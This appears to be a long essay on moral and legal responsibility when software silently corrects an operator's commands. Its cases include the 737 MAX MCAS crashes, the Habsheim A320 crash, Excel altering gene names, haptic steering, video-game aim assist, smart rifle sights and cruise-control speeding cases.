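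Shared control can undermine accountability as well as culpability. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the two; accountability is the ability to explain what happened and why. If the machine stores only the executed action, the operator's sincere account of her command won't match the record, and no one will be able to show that she is right. Someone may then deserve blame even if nobody can work out who.

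Sven Nyholm replied to the gap argument in 2018 that these machines act under human supervision, somewhat as an employee acts under a manager, and that the humans in charge bear the responsibility. His reply works well for a surgeon who has tuned her own tremor filter and can turn it off, but badly for an operator who can't supervise the software because she doesn't know it is changing her commands. If anyone supervises the software in that case, it is the people who monitor its performance and release its updates.

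### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, which *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) summarises:

- Tracking: the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive in the situation.
- Tracing: its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands its capabilities, its limits and its likely effects.

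A lane-keeper that responds only to lane markings fails the tracking condition when the driver leaves the lane to avoid the ladder, because the driver has a decisive reason that the system cannot register. The same lane-keeper may meet the condition on an empty motorway, where the driver has reason to stay in lane. Tremor filtering meets it nearly all the time.

Neither condition requires the operator to know about a correction. Tracing is satisfied if an engineer understands the filter, so a machine could be under meaningful human control even if the person holding the joystick did not know what it was doing to her commands. The conditions help establish whether some human is answerable, but that human need not be the operator. Whether a system meets the tracking condition also depends on which people count as relevant. The robot that Nikolaidis and colleagues built to steer people toward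 a particular bottle responded to the experimenters' preference at first, and to the participant's only if she persisted.

Observers' blame only partly follows these conditions. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments with 780 people, who read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died as a result. In the first experiment, people blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary. They blamed her far less when the system ran without her. The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, people put more blame on the hospital's board and the IT staff who had designed the system, although the conditions explained only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Blame for the nurse did not measurably change.

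An operator using software that silently corrects her commands looks to observers like the nurse who approves each decision. If people judge the operator as they judged the nurse, evidence of bad design will increase the designers' blame without reducing hers. They might blame her less if they learned that the software had changed her input, but the experiment did not test this because it varied only the nurse's role and the system's design.

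## What changes when the operator is not told

Neither observers nor the operator can take a silent correction into account if nobody tells them about it. But operators can be uninformed in different ways. A surgeon who switches on a tremor filter and never notices it working is much better placed to account for its corrections than a pilot who has never heard of the software moving her aircraft's tail.

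### Four kinds of silence

In the most serious case, the operator doesn't know that the system exists. If the machine behaves oddly, she will look for the cause in her own commands, the weather or a broken part. She hasn't consented to the corrections, since consent requires some idea of what one is agreeing to. She may have a switch within reach that would stop them, but she has no particular reason to try it.

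More often, the operator knows about the system but not when it acts. She can then decide whether to use it, and can suspect it when something goes wrong. She still can't object to a particular correction as it happens, so in practice she can override the system only by switching it off beforehand. A general warning may help little, as shown by the typists who took credit for the computer's work even after being warned.

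Some systems keep a record that the operator can consult afterwards. If she has some reason to look at it, the record lets her judge her own skill better, change the settings and defend herself against blame. But she can override a correction at that point only if its effect is reversible, so she could retype a word but not undo a surgical cut.

Finally, the operator may have agreed in advance to corrections she won't notice. One agreement can cover thousands of them, and she may even agree to give up her override. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When he gives that order, they tie him tighter. They disobey this order but carry out his earlier decision. A surgeon who sets a forbidden zone before an operation does something similar.

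Odysseus knew what the song would do to him, chose the remedy himself and was tied up only until the ship had passed. Advance consent to a machine's corrections is weaker if the knowledge, the choice or the time limit is missing. The operator needs to know what kinds of change the software makes, how large they can be and what it does when a sensor fails. Designers can easily leave out sensor failure, because they tend to describe a system as it behaves when it works. The person who agrees may also not be the one affected, as when an airline chooses an aircraft that its pilots have to fly.

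### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

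Boeing added MCAS because of the MAX's engines, according to a review of the aircraft by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). They are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and farther forward. Close to a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, the engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the pilot had to pull harder. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the previous model, so pilots weren't supposed to notice MCAS.

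MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor was a replacement that read about 21° too high, so MCAS treated normal flight as the approach to a stall. Indonesia's transport accident investigators, KNKT, concluded in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair company in Florida had most likely miscalibrated the sensor.

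A pilot could interrupt MCAS by using a thumb switch to move, or trim, the stabilizer back. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing had at first limited each activation to 0.6° of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. The stabilizer could move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two full activations without a correction could move it all the way. Pulling back on the column normally stops electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed MCAS to override that feature.

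The Lion Air captain kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes by trimming the nose up each time the software trimmed it down. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning this. Over the next 50 seconds or so, the software trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The force on his control column rose above 100 pounds (the regulatory limit is 75), and the aircraft dived. KNKT couldn't determine why the captain had said nothing. He may not have realised how much he was trimming.

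A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. After MCAS had activated 12 times in about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they used the cutout switches to cut electric power to the stabilizer, then adjusted it by hand with a wheel for the rest of the flight. They knew no more about MCAS than the next crew did, so their success shows that a crew could handle the fault without knowing about the software. But their captain had discussed the new sensor with an engineer before take-off, and he could ask an off-duty colleague on board for help. They didn't mention the continuous stall warning or the cutout switches in the aircraft's log, so the next crew didn't have the most useful information.

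### Why pilots didn't know about MCAS

In March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and the list of differences from earlier 737s, and the FAA agreed. According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews wouldn't normally encounter it, and that existing procedures would handle any malfunction.

Manuals have to leave things out, and a pilot doesn't need to know every calculation in the flight computer. But Boeing and the FAA hadn't discussed a failure like the one on the Lion Air flight. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The relevant procedure was for a "runaway stabilizer", one that keeps moving without a command. MCAS stopped and started, and the stabilizer responded normally whenever a pilot used the thumb switch, so the fault didn't look like a runaway.

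Other warnings made it harder to recognise. The captain's column shook for most of the flight to warn of a stall, and the noise may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The crew should also have seen an alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air hadn't bought.

By the second crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a false sensor reading, and Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but at high speed the force on the stabilizer was apparently too great for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They then went back to electric trim. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a database of accidents, the captain trimmed the nose up twice for one second each while pulling with about 100 pounds of force.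 Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time, and neither pilot could hold the nose up. Disclosure had given the crew some knowledge of MCAS but no override they could use in that situation.

### How investigators divided the causes

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Five concerned the aircraft's design, certification and manuals, including the use of a single sensor and the missing alert. Two concerned the repair and installation of the sensor, and one concerned the previous crew's incomplete log entry. The last was that the crew had not effectively managed the repeated activations, the many warnings and the calls from air traffic control. Instructors had noted some of the same weaknesses during both pilots' training. KNKT also criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing and of the repair company.

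The Ethiopian investigators put more weight on the software. Their report, as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, gives repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS as the most probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in the investigation, objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. The US House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

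These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A correct sensor, a comparison of the two sensors or early use of the cutout switches would each probably have saved the Lion Air flight. The absence of each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, and counting the items on KNKT's list doesn't show how much of the blame each party bears. KNKT listed the items in chronological order and stated that it didn't intend to assign blame.

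The parties differ more clearly in what they knew. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS used one sensor and had years to consider what would happen if that sensor failed. The Lion Air pilots had about 11 minutes in the air and didn't know that MCAS existed. Treating their mistakes as the main cause would be a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. As for authorship, the pilots' inputs helped determine the aircraft's path, but neither they nor Boeing intended the dive. The software was carrying out a general plan to lower the nose near a stall, but the aircraft wasn't near a stall.

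### What the FAA required before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Among the changes the FAA required were these:

- MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5°.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and using the thumb switch no longer resets it.
- It can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to control the aircraft with the column alone.
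- The alert for disagreement between the sensors works on every MAX.
- A second monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down faulty stabilizer commands.

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete new training that covered MCAS. Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft.

MCAS still acts without a message when it works properly, but pilots now know about it, and its limits let them overpower it. The FAA also no longer accepts that safety after a stabilizer failure should depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. When operators can't be expected to notice a correction, a limit that lets them overpower it may protect them better than a message would.

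### The limits that pilots knew about at Habsheim

On 26 June 1988, an Air France Airbus A320 with 136 people on board flew low over the airfield at Habsheim, in eastern France, during an air show. It failed to climb away in time and sank into the trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died.

An A320 pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers limit the angle of attack, so when a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft goes only to the highest angle the software allows, and the wing shouldn't stall. Airbus advertised this protection, and the captain, Michel Asseline, knew it well. He planned to use it to show how slowly the aircraft could fly.

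The plan was to pass at 100 feet, but the aircraft flew over at about 30 feet. The French investigators blamed the low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late application of full power. Jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle. Asseline replied that the engines had responded too slowly and that the computers had kept him from raising the nose when he pulled back. In 1997 a court convicted him of involuntary manslaughter, along with his co-pilot, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club that had organised the show. An appeal court later increased his sentence.

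The nose behaviour Asseline complained about was part of the aircraft's design. At that speed and with so little thrust, a steeper angle might have briefly gained a little height, or it might have stalled the wing and made the crash worse. He knew the limit existed and had planned his manoeuvre around it, so he had accepted it as the Lion Air pilots never accepted MCAS. That makes him answerable for flying so low and slowly with little thrust in reserve.

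Even a pilot who understands that the computers will prevent a stall can misjudge how the aircraft will respond close to the trees. Asseline claimed that the engines or computers had departed from their published behaviour. If they had, his consent wouldn't have covered it. The investigators found no such fault, but his supporters questioned whether the flight recorders were genuine, so the argument over responsibility depended partly on whether people trusted the recorder data.

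### Spreadsheets that turned genes into dates

Silent correction can do damage for years without causing an accident. Biologists often keep lists of genes in Microsoft Excel, which by default converts text that looks like a date to a date. A researcher who typed or imported SEPT2, the name of a human gene, would find "2-Sep" in the cell. Excel stored the date as a number and didn't keep the original letters. It also treated some laboratory identifiers as numbers, reading 2310009E13 as 2310009 followed by 13 zeros and displaying a rounded value.

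Barry Zeeberg and colleagues warned biologists about the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta used a program to check the spreadsheets published with articles in 18 journals. They found gene name errors in 704 of the 3,597 articles with gene lists, or about 20 per cent. A follow-up study, *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned* (2021), found them in 3,436 of 11,117 articles, or about 31 per cent. The second study covered more journals, so the problem may not have grown by that much, but the earlier warnings had not ended it.

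Anyone who looked at the right cell could see the conversion, but few people would look there. If 27 gene names in a list of 20,000 have turned into dates, someone who checks 50 rows at random will miss all of them about 93 per cent of the time. Most users knew that Excel reformats dates, but not that it was doing this to their data. They had never agreed to have gene names changed, and for many years Excel had no general setting to prevent it. Users could protect a column by formatting it as text before entering the data, but only if they already expected the problem.

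In 2020, the committee that names human genes announced that it had renamed 27 of them over the previous year, largely to avoid these errors. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Geneticists changed their vocabulary to suit the spreadsheet software, much as people who steer robots sometimes change their commands to suit the assistance. In 2023, Microsoft added an option to turn off automatic conversions.

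The conversion is a plain case of substitution, because a researcher who enters SEPT2 as a gene name gets a date in September instead. The researchers were still responsible for checking what they published under their names. But the same error appears in a fifth of articles, so more careful proofreading is unlikely to be enough. A safer default would have prevented most of these errors.

### Corrections that the operator can feel

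Engineers can make many of these corrections noticeable without filling a screen with messages. In haptic shared control, the machine pushes on the same wheel or stick that the operator is holding, so she feels what it is doing and can yield or resist. Lane-keeping motors are a familiar example.

A simple model treats the motor and the driver's arms as two springs, each pulling the steering wheel toward the angle that it or she is aiming for. If the motor has stiffness K and her arms have stiffness k, the wheel settles at

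wheel angle = α · machine's angle + (1 − α) · driver's angle, where α = K / (K + k)

This is the linear blend again, except that the driver can change the arbitration weight herself by tensing her arms. Suppose the machine's target is 10° to the left and hers is straight ahead. If her arms are as stiff as the motor, α is 0.5 and the wheel turns 5°. If she makes them three times as stiff, α falls to 0.25 and the wheel turns 2.5°. She also feels the motor pull harder, so she can tell that the disagreement has grown. The model leaves out the forces from the tyres, but it shows how the driver can both sense the disagreement and override the machine through the same physical contact.

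Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie tested the idea in 2005 with 11 people in a driving simulator. A motorised wheel improved their lane-following by at least 30 per cent. It also reduced their need to look at the road by 29 per cent or, when they had a second task, shortened their reaction time by 18 milliseconds. In a 2012 simulator experiment with 42 people, Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer found that haptic support reduced the largest sideways errors in curves by 11 per cent, with less steering effort. Full automation reduced them by 35 per cent but left people only to supervise. Keeping the driver involved can therefore be less accurate than full automation, at least while the automation works properly.

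In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, Bastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive with guidance that was either continuous or began only when the car strayed half a metre from the centre of the lane. Both kinds prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and people preferred it, but their steering forces varied more, a sign that they were sometimes fighting the motor. Their steering also got worse briefly when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, so they had come to depend on it even though they could feel it all along.

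An operator also cannot tell what is causing a force just by feeling it. The Lion Air first officer could feel a pull of 100 pounds on his column, but he could not tell from it that a sensor was faulty. Haptic control therefore works best when the operator already knows about the system and can see what it might be reacting to, such as a lane marking. It is little help when a system corrects a spreadsheet, and a surgeon who felt every twitch that a tremor filter removed might operate worse.

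### What a recorder has to store

After an accident, investigators can reconstruct a correction only if the machine kept the operator's command separate from its own. They need at least the following, all timed by the same clock:

| What to store | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Operator's command before processing | What she did |
| Software's own command | What it added, removed or blocked |
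| Sensor readings and the software's estimates | Why it acted |
| Executed action | What the machine did |
| Settings, operating mode and software version | Which rules applied, and whether the system was on |
| Warnings and forces sent to the operator | What she could have known |

The Lion Air recorder shows why it matters to record pilot and automatic inputs separately. It stored 1,790 kinds of data, including pilot trim, automatic trim, the stabilizer's position and the readings of both angle sensors. KNKT could therefore count at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. If the recorder had stored only the stabilizer's position, KNKT could have seen from its data that the stabilizer moved back and forth, but not who or what had moved it. On the previous flight, the recorder stored an automatic command with no stabilizer movement after it, so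 KNKT concluded that the crew had used the cutout switches.

Car recorders usually store much less. The data that US rules specify include the angle of the steering wheel, but a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn the same wheel, so the angle doesn't show which of them turned it. To find out whether the motor resisted a driver who was steering around a ladder, investigators would need the torque each applied. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that can steer themselves within a lane, requires the car to record each time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input, but it doesn't apply to ordinary lane-keeping assistance.

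The length of the recording matters too. The older US standard covered five seconds before a crash, and a rule issued in 2024 extends this to 20. Twenty seconds is enough to capture a swerve but would have missed most of the Lion Air captain's struggle with MCAS.

Software that learns or uses random numbers needs a fuller record. Yoneda and colleagues' assistance, for example, uses random noise, so repeating a command can produce a different movement. Investigators would need a record of the output. To test what a different command would have done, they would also need the exact version of the model and the random numbers it used. Storing all this for every small correction takes space and creates a detailed file on the operator, which an employer could use to monitor her. A machine could instead keep the full data briefly and save them permanently after a collision, a large correction or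 a request from the operator.

The operator also needs access to the record. If only the manufacturer can read it, she has to rely on a party that may share the blame. The dispute over the Habsheim recorders suggests that investigators need a secure way to show that nobody has changed the data since the accident, such as a digital signature and an independent copy.

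## Aim assist and the credit for a hit

In a shooting game, the software has both the player's push on the stick and the final path of the shot, so it could keep an almost perfect record of every correction. Arguments about aim assist are mostly about whether a player who hit with the software's help deserves the points, the win or the prize money.

### Four ways to make a target easier to hit

Aim assist changes one or both of the quantities in Fitts's law, a formula for how hard it is to point at something:

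difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / width)

The distance is how far the pointer has to travel, and the width is the size of the target. A target 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Doubling the width or halving the distance lowers this to 3 bits. *Aim Assistance in Video Games* (Kostic, Kisic and colleagues, 2026) sorts techniques by which quantity they change. Two techniques can make a shot equally easy but leave different parts of the aiming to the player, so we can't assign credit for the hit from the formula alone.

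*Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games* (Vicencio-Moreira, 2016) describes a custom-built game that implemented the main aim-assist techniques, with assistance levels from 1 to 10. One technique, sticky targets, slows the crosshair while it is over an opponent. At level 8, the game divided the player's movement by 12, so a movement that would normally move the crosshair 60 pixels moved it 5. The player still has to find the opponent, bring the crosshair there and choose every direction it moves in. The software only makes the final adjustments finer, much as motion scaling does for a surgeon.

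With target gravity, the game averaged the positions of all visible opponents, giving more weight to nearer ones, and pulled the crosshair toward the result. With one opponent 10 metres away and another 20 metres away, that point is a fifth of the way from the nearer to the farther, where there may be nothing to shoot. The pull worked only while the player was already moving toward the point, so she began the movement herself and the software supplied part of the rest.

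An area cursor enlarges the target's hit area, as if the player were firing a huge bullet. Without help, the centre of the crosshair had to be on the opponent for a shot to hit. At level 8, the opponent only had to be within about 50 pixels of the centre. The crosshair still goes exactly where the player puts it, but a hit requires less accuracy. If two opponents are inside the area, the software picks the one nearer the centre.

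Bullet magnetism bends the shot after the player has fired. At level 8, it turned a miss of up to about 72 centimetres into a hit, and in a later version of the game, the highest level corrected misses of up to about two metres. If the shot was going to hit the body, the software redirected it to the head, where it did more damage. The player's aim determines whether the shot passes close enough to be corrected, but not exactly where it lands.

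### What aim assist did in experiments

In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, 2011), area cursors and target gravity narrowed the score gap between stronger and weaker players in a two-dimensional shooting gallery. Gravity did much worse in Vicencio-Moreira's three-dimensional game, where it improved nothing when 12 people shot at stationary targets. Bending shots toward targets and enlarging hit areas increased the number of targets these players destroyed, while sticky targets raised only the share of shots that hit.

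Another 16 people played a more realistic level with 12 armed opponents and 8 friendly turtles to avoid shooting. Only target lock, which moves the crosshair to the nearest opponent's head at the press of a button, helped consistently, and players found it the most noticeable technique. Bent shots still led to more hits on the head and fewer deaths. In a third study, 15 people played a shorter level. Bent shots made them more accurate, faster and less likely to die when there were no turtles, and they didn't notice the bending. The thesis's text reports that they also failed to notice it when they used a sniper rifle with turtles present, but its table of results shows that they did.

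Vicencio-Moreira suggests that bent shots and larger hit areas worked well because they act only after the player has aimed. Gravity and stickiness change the crosshair's movement while the player is still steering it, so she may end up fighting them. Correcting the shot after the player has aimed makes bent shots pleasant to use, but it also gives her no chance to resist the correction. All of these studies used a mouse, whereas commercial games mainly give aim assist to thumbstick players, who need it more.

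Better aim did not always produce closer matches. Ten novices each played an expert, and players got more help as they fell further behind. Enlarging the hit areas improved accuracy, but neither this nor bending shots toward targets significantly narrowed the gap in scores. Novices often got lost, while experts knew where to find health packs.

Fifteen more pairs of unequal players then tried stronger help. One version kept bending shots for 30 seconds after the scores became level. A combined version also showed both players where their opponent was and adjusted the damage. At the highest level of help, the weaker player could kill with two body shots and survive almost 50.

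| Help for the player who was behind | Matches the weaker player won, out of 15 | Weaker players who called it fair | Stronger players who called it fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Larger hit area | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Bent shots | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Bent shots, kept on longer | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Combined version | 4 | 13 | 10 |

Both players enjoyed the last two versions more than unassisted matches, although the stronger player still usually won. The researchers had told everyone that some rounds might include help, yet players rated the amount they had received at only about 2 to 4 out of 10. Weaker players felt more competent with bent shots and the combined version. Vicencio-Moreira infers from this that they credited their better results to their own ability, as people often do when software helps them.

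Aim assist might also stop players from learning to aim. According to Kostic and colleagues, a 2016 experiment by Gutwin and colleagues compared players who practised with and without aim assist, and found no significant difference in how much they had improved once the assist was removed. Huang, Elangovan and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning*. They compared constant with intermittent visual help in training people to sense their own movements, and neither group learned. Their task was very different from a shooting game, so Gutwin's result is more relevant here, though it doesn't rule out a small difference.

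### Telling players about the help

Designers often hide aim assist because they expect players to resent it. *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience* (Depping, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when players know about it. Davison's Washington Post article *Aim assist in the crosshairs* (2020) reports Mandryk's account of the findings. Knowing that some players had help did no harm, and even players without it enjoyed the closer matches more. Weaker players felt more competent and less tense. Winners tended to credit their own skill, while losers claimed the other player was getting help.

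Mandryk stressed that people were playing casually and might judge fairness very differently in serious competition. But other studies had similar results. Weaker players in Bateman and colleagues' experiment still approved of the help after learning about it. In *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games*, Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten experiments and found that disclosure did not reduce enjoyment and, in several, made players feel more competent.

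Knowing that help exists may not be enough for players. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino and Gutwin (2023) studied ten non-gamers trying two partly automated games. They describe how such players can lose track of which actions are theirs and which are the software's.

### What the player deserves credit for

The philosopher Ernest Sosa uses an archer to explain when a success belongs to someone's skill. The archer shoots skilfully, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back, so that it hits the target. The shot was both skilful and accurate, but it was not accurate *because* it was skilful. Sosa therefore denies that the hit is an achievement of the archer's skill.

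Bullet magnetism resembles the second gust, except that it corrects only shots that pass close to the target. A player whose shot would have missed by 50 centimetres deserves credit for getting that close, which a worse player might not have done. She doesn't deserve credit for a headshot when she aimed at the chest. Similarly, a player with an area cursor has hit a target, but a bigger one than the screen shows. Players with aim assist usually still deserve some credit, but for doing something easier than the scoreboard suggests.

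If everyone in a match has the same aim assist, they are all performing the same easier task and their scores remain comparable. Problems start when players with different amounts of assistance compete for the same prize.

### Where rule-makers draw the line

In Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike, players shoot inaccurately while running. Skilled players stop quickly by releasing one direction key and tapping the opposite one, which takes precise timing. In 2024, keyboard makers promoted a feature that does part of this automatically. If the player presses the second key while still holding the first, the keyboard cancels the first. That August, Valve announced that it would no longer allow scripts or hardware that automate this skill, and that it might remove players from its official servers if it suspected them of triggering several actions with a single input.

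The keyboard does exactly what the player wants, she bought it for that purpose, and she can switch the feature off. Judged by whether her goal survives, its change to her input is a correction, not a substitution. Valve's rule is based instead on whether the player performs the skill that the game is meant to test.

Formula One's sporting rules require the driver to drive the car "alone and unaided". Taken literally, this would exclude a great deal that the sport permits. The technical rules have allowed power steering, provided it only reduces the effort of turning the wheel, and gearboxes that change gear when the driver asks, though the car may not choose the gear. Traction control alters the driver's command automatically, cutting engine power when the wheels start to spin. As Davison recounts, Formula One banned traction control, allowed it again for a few years, then banned it a second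 time.

At the 2016 British Grand Prix, the stewards applied the same rule to spoken advice. Nico Rosberg's team told him over the radio to avoid seventh gear because of a fault, and he received a ten-second penalty that dropped him from second place to third. Nobody else had touched his controls, but his engineers had made a decision that the stewards thought he should have made himself. The sport abandoned that reading within weeks, when it lifted most of its radio restrictions.

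Formula One is mainly concerned with who makes the driving decisions, while Valve also protects players' skill in carrying out their own decisions. A device that performs a well-timed movement on request can therefore be acceptable in a racing car but forbidden on a keyboard.

Games that allow controller aim assist use another criterion, which is whether the help offsets a worse device. Mandryk told Davison that research since the 1980s leaves no question that a mouse is faster and more accurate than a thumbstick. But when a 14-year-old known as sF Roller won $25,000 in a Fortnite tournament in 2020 and tweeted "thank you aim assist", professionals who used a mouse were furious, and some called the feature a form of cheating.

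Their complaint has some merit, because aim assist does not exactly offset the thumbstick's disadvantage. Dalton Hester, who plays Apex Legends with a controller, told Davison that controllers tend to win at about 10 feet, while a mouse is better at long range. A single setting can therefore give controller players too much help in one fight and too little in another. Aim assist may also free their attention for other tasks, such as listening for opponents.

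Game companies have mostly adjusted the strength of aim assist instead of removing it. Epic, which makes Fortnite, weakened it on PCs after the 2020 dispute, and the makers of Apex Legends cut it by a quarter in PC matches in 2024. Michael Grzesiek, a former Counter-Strike professional, proposed separate competitions for mouse and controller players. This would be the clearest solution, since nobody would have to calculate how much aim assist makes a controller equal to a mouse, but it would split up friends and audiences.

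Whether aim assistance is a cheat depends as much on permission as on how it works. *XGuardian* (2026), a paper on detecting cheats, describes aimbots, which move the crosshair onto opponents. Built-in target gravity does the same thing more weakly. An aimbot is a cheat partly because it is much stronger, but also because the player installed it secretly and her opponents never agreed to play against it.

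### Help that offsets a disability

A player whose disability keeps her from moving a thumbstick precisely has a stronger claim to help than one who could switch to a mouse. But fairness to her is a separate issue from what the contest measures. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that the PGA Tour had to let Casey Martin, a golfer with a circulatory disorder in his leg, ride in a cart between shots. The majority held that walking was not essential to the game. Martin still made every stroke himself, whereas aim assist supplies part of a skill that most shooting games are designed to test.

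An organiser can decide that a contest is mainly about skills other than aiming, such as positioning and timing. Games that help thumbstick users aim have already moved in that direction. Some also compensate for slow connections. WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, describes aim assistance that increases with a player's network delay.

In *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) had four players with upper-limb disabilities compete against five without. Aim assist cut the average difference in score from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Both groups rated the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable, whether or not the researchers disclosed the help. Seven of the nine players thought organisers should disclose it anyway. The disabled players saw no need to hide it, and less skilled opponents said knowing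 about it would make a loss easier to accept. Nine people are too few to show how a professional league would react.

Some players need help with more than aiming. *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (2026) studied 13 people who shared the controls of a game with a copilot, either another person or a software agent. It is more accurate to credit a win to the pair, as in two-person rally driving, than to argue over the disabled player's share.

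Sports such as golf often even out a contest by adjusting the score. A golfer with a handicap hits every ball herself, and her opponent knows the exact size of the adjustment. Gordon and colleagues classified 27 ways of balancing video games and found none that left both players' normal play unchanged. A points handicap would narrow the gap in scores without altering anyone's shots, so there would be no doubt about who had hit what. It wouldn't help someone who can't play without assistance, though.

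### Sights that delay the shot

With some sights for real rifles, a person chooses the target and pulls the trigger, but the sight delays the shot until the weapon is aligned. The Texas company TrackingPoint began selling rifles with such sights to the public in 2013, and the Israeli company Smart Shooter makes similar sights for armies.

Commentators disagree about who fires. In 2013 a hunter told the American broadcaster NPR that TrackingPoint's rifle undermined "fair chase", the principle that a hunter should not have an improper advantage over the animal. Smart Shooter stresses that a person always decides whether to fire. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons partly supports the company's view, because it classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only targets that an operator has selected.

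The hunter and the company can both be right, because he was talking about credit for marksmanship and the company about responsibility for the decision. *XGuardian* counts triggerbots as cheats in games because they fire automatically when the crosshair is over an opponent, and choosing the moment is part of the skill. Someone who kills a person with a delayed-fire sight may deserve no credit for accuracy, but she is as responsible for the death as if she had aimed perfectly, because the machine carried out the shot she asked for.

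Her responsibility is harder to judge if the situation changes during the delay, for example if the target surrenders or a bystander steps in the way. If she had time to notice and cancel the shot, she is responsible for letting it go ahead. If she didn't, she is responsible for accepting the risk of a delay, and shares that responsibility with those who designed the sight and those who issued it to her.

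## Legal responsibility for harm by cars and surgical robots

Courts seldom have to decide who authored a movement that an AI corrected. A criminal court decides whether the defendant did something the law forbids, with the state of mind the offence requires, while a civil court decides who must pay for an injury and how much. The two can reach different conclusions about the same crash, and neither conclusion has to match how much of the outcome the operator determined.

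### Criminal law and the voluntary act

A crime normally requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act by someone who had a duty to, so a man whose arm hits a bystander during a seizure has not committed assault. Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Minor traffic offences often don't, so a driver can be guilty of speeding without knowing how fast she is going. If her car's equipment caused the speeding, almost her only defence is that she did not act voluntarily.

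Two American drivers tried arguments of this kind after their cruise control went wrong. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey appeal court upheld the conviction of a man caught at 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. He testified that he had set the device to 50 and the car "took off". He argued that he wasn't driving and that he had meant to obey the limit. The court replied that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it, and that he could have disengaged the device by touching the brake.

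In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas case, a driver accused of speeding offered to prove that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that pressing the off button and tapping the brakes had not stopped it immediately. The court accepted that a driver has a defence if an unforeseen event that he neither caused nor could prevent makes him speed. But it held that a fault in the cruise control was not such an event, because he had chosen to switch the device on. It distinguished the fault from an unexpected failure of the brakes or throttle, which are parts a car can't do without. The driver had also managed to stop when the police told him to.

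Both decisions depend on the driver having delegated a task to a machine while keeping the duty that went with it. This reasoning is much weaker for a silent correction, because a driver has not delegated anything to software they have never heard of.

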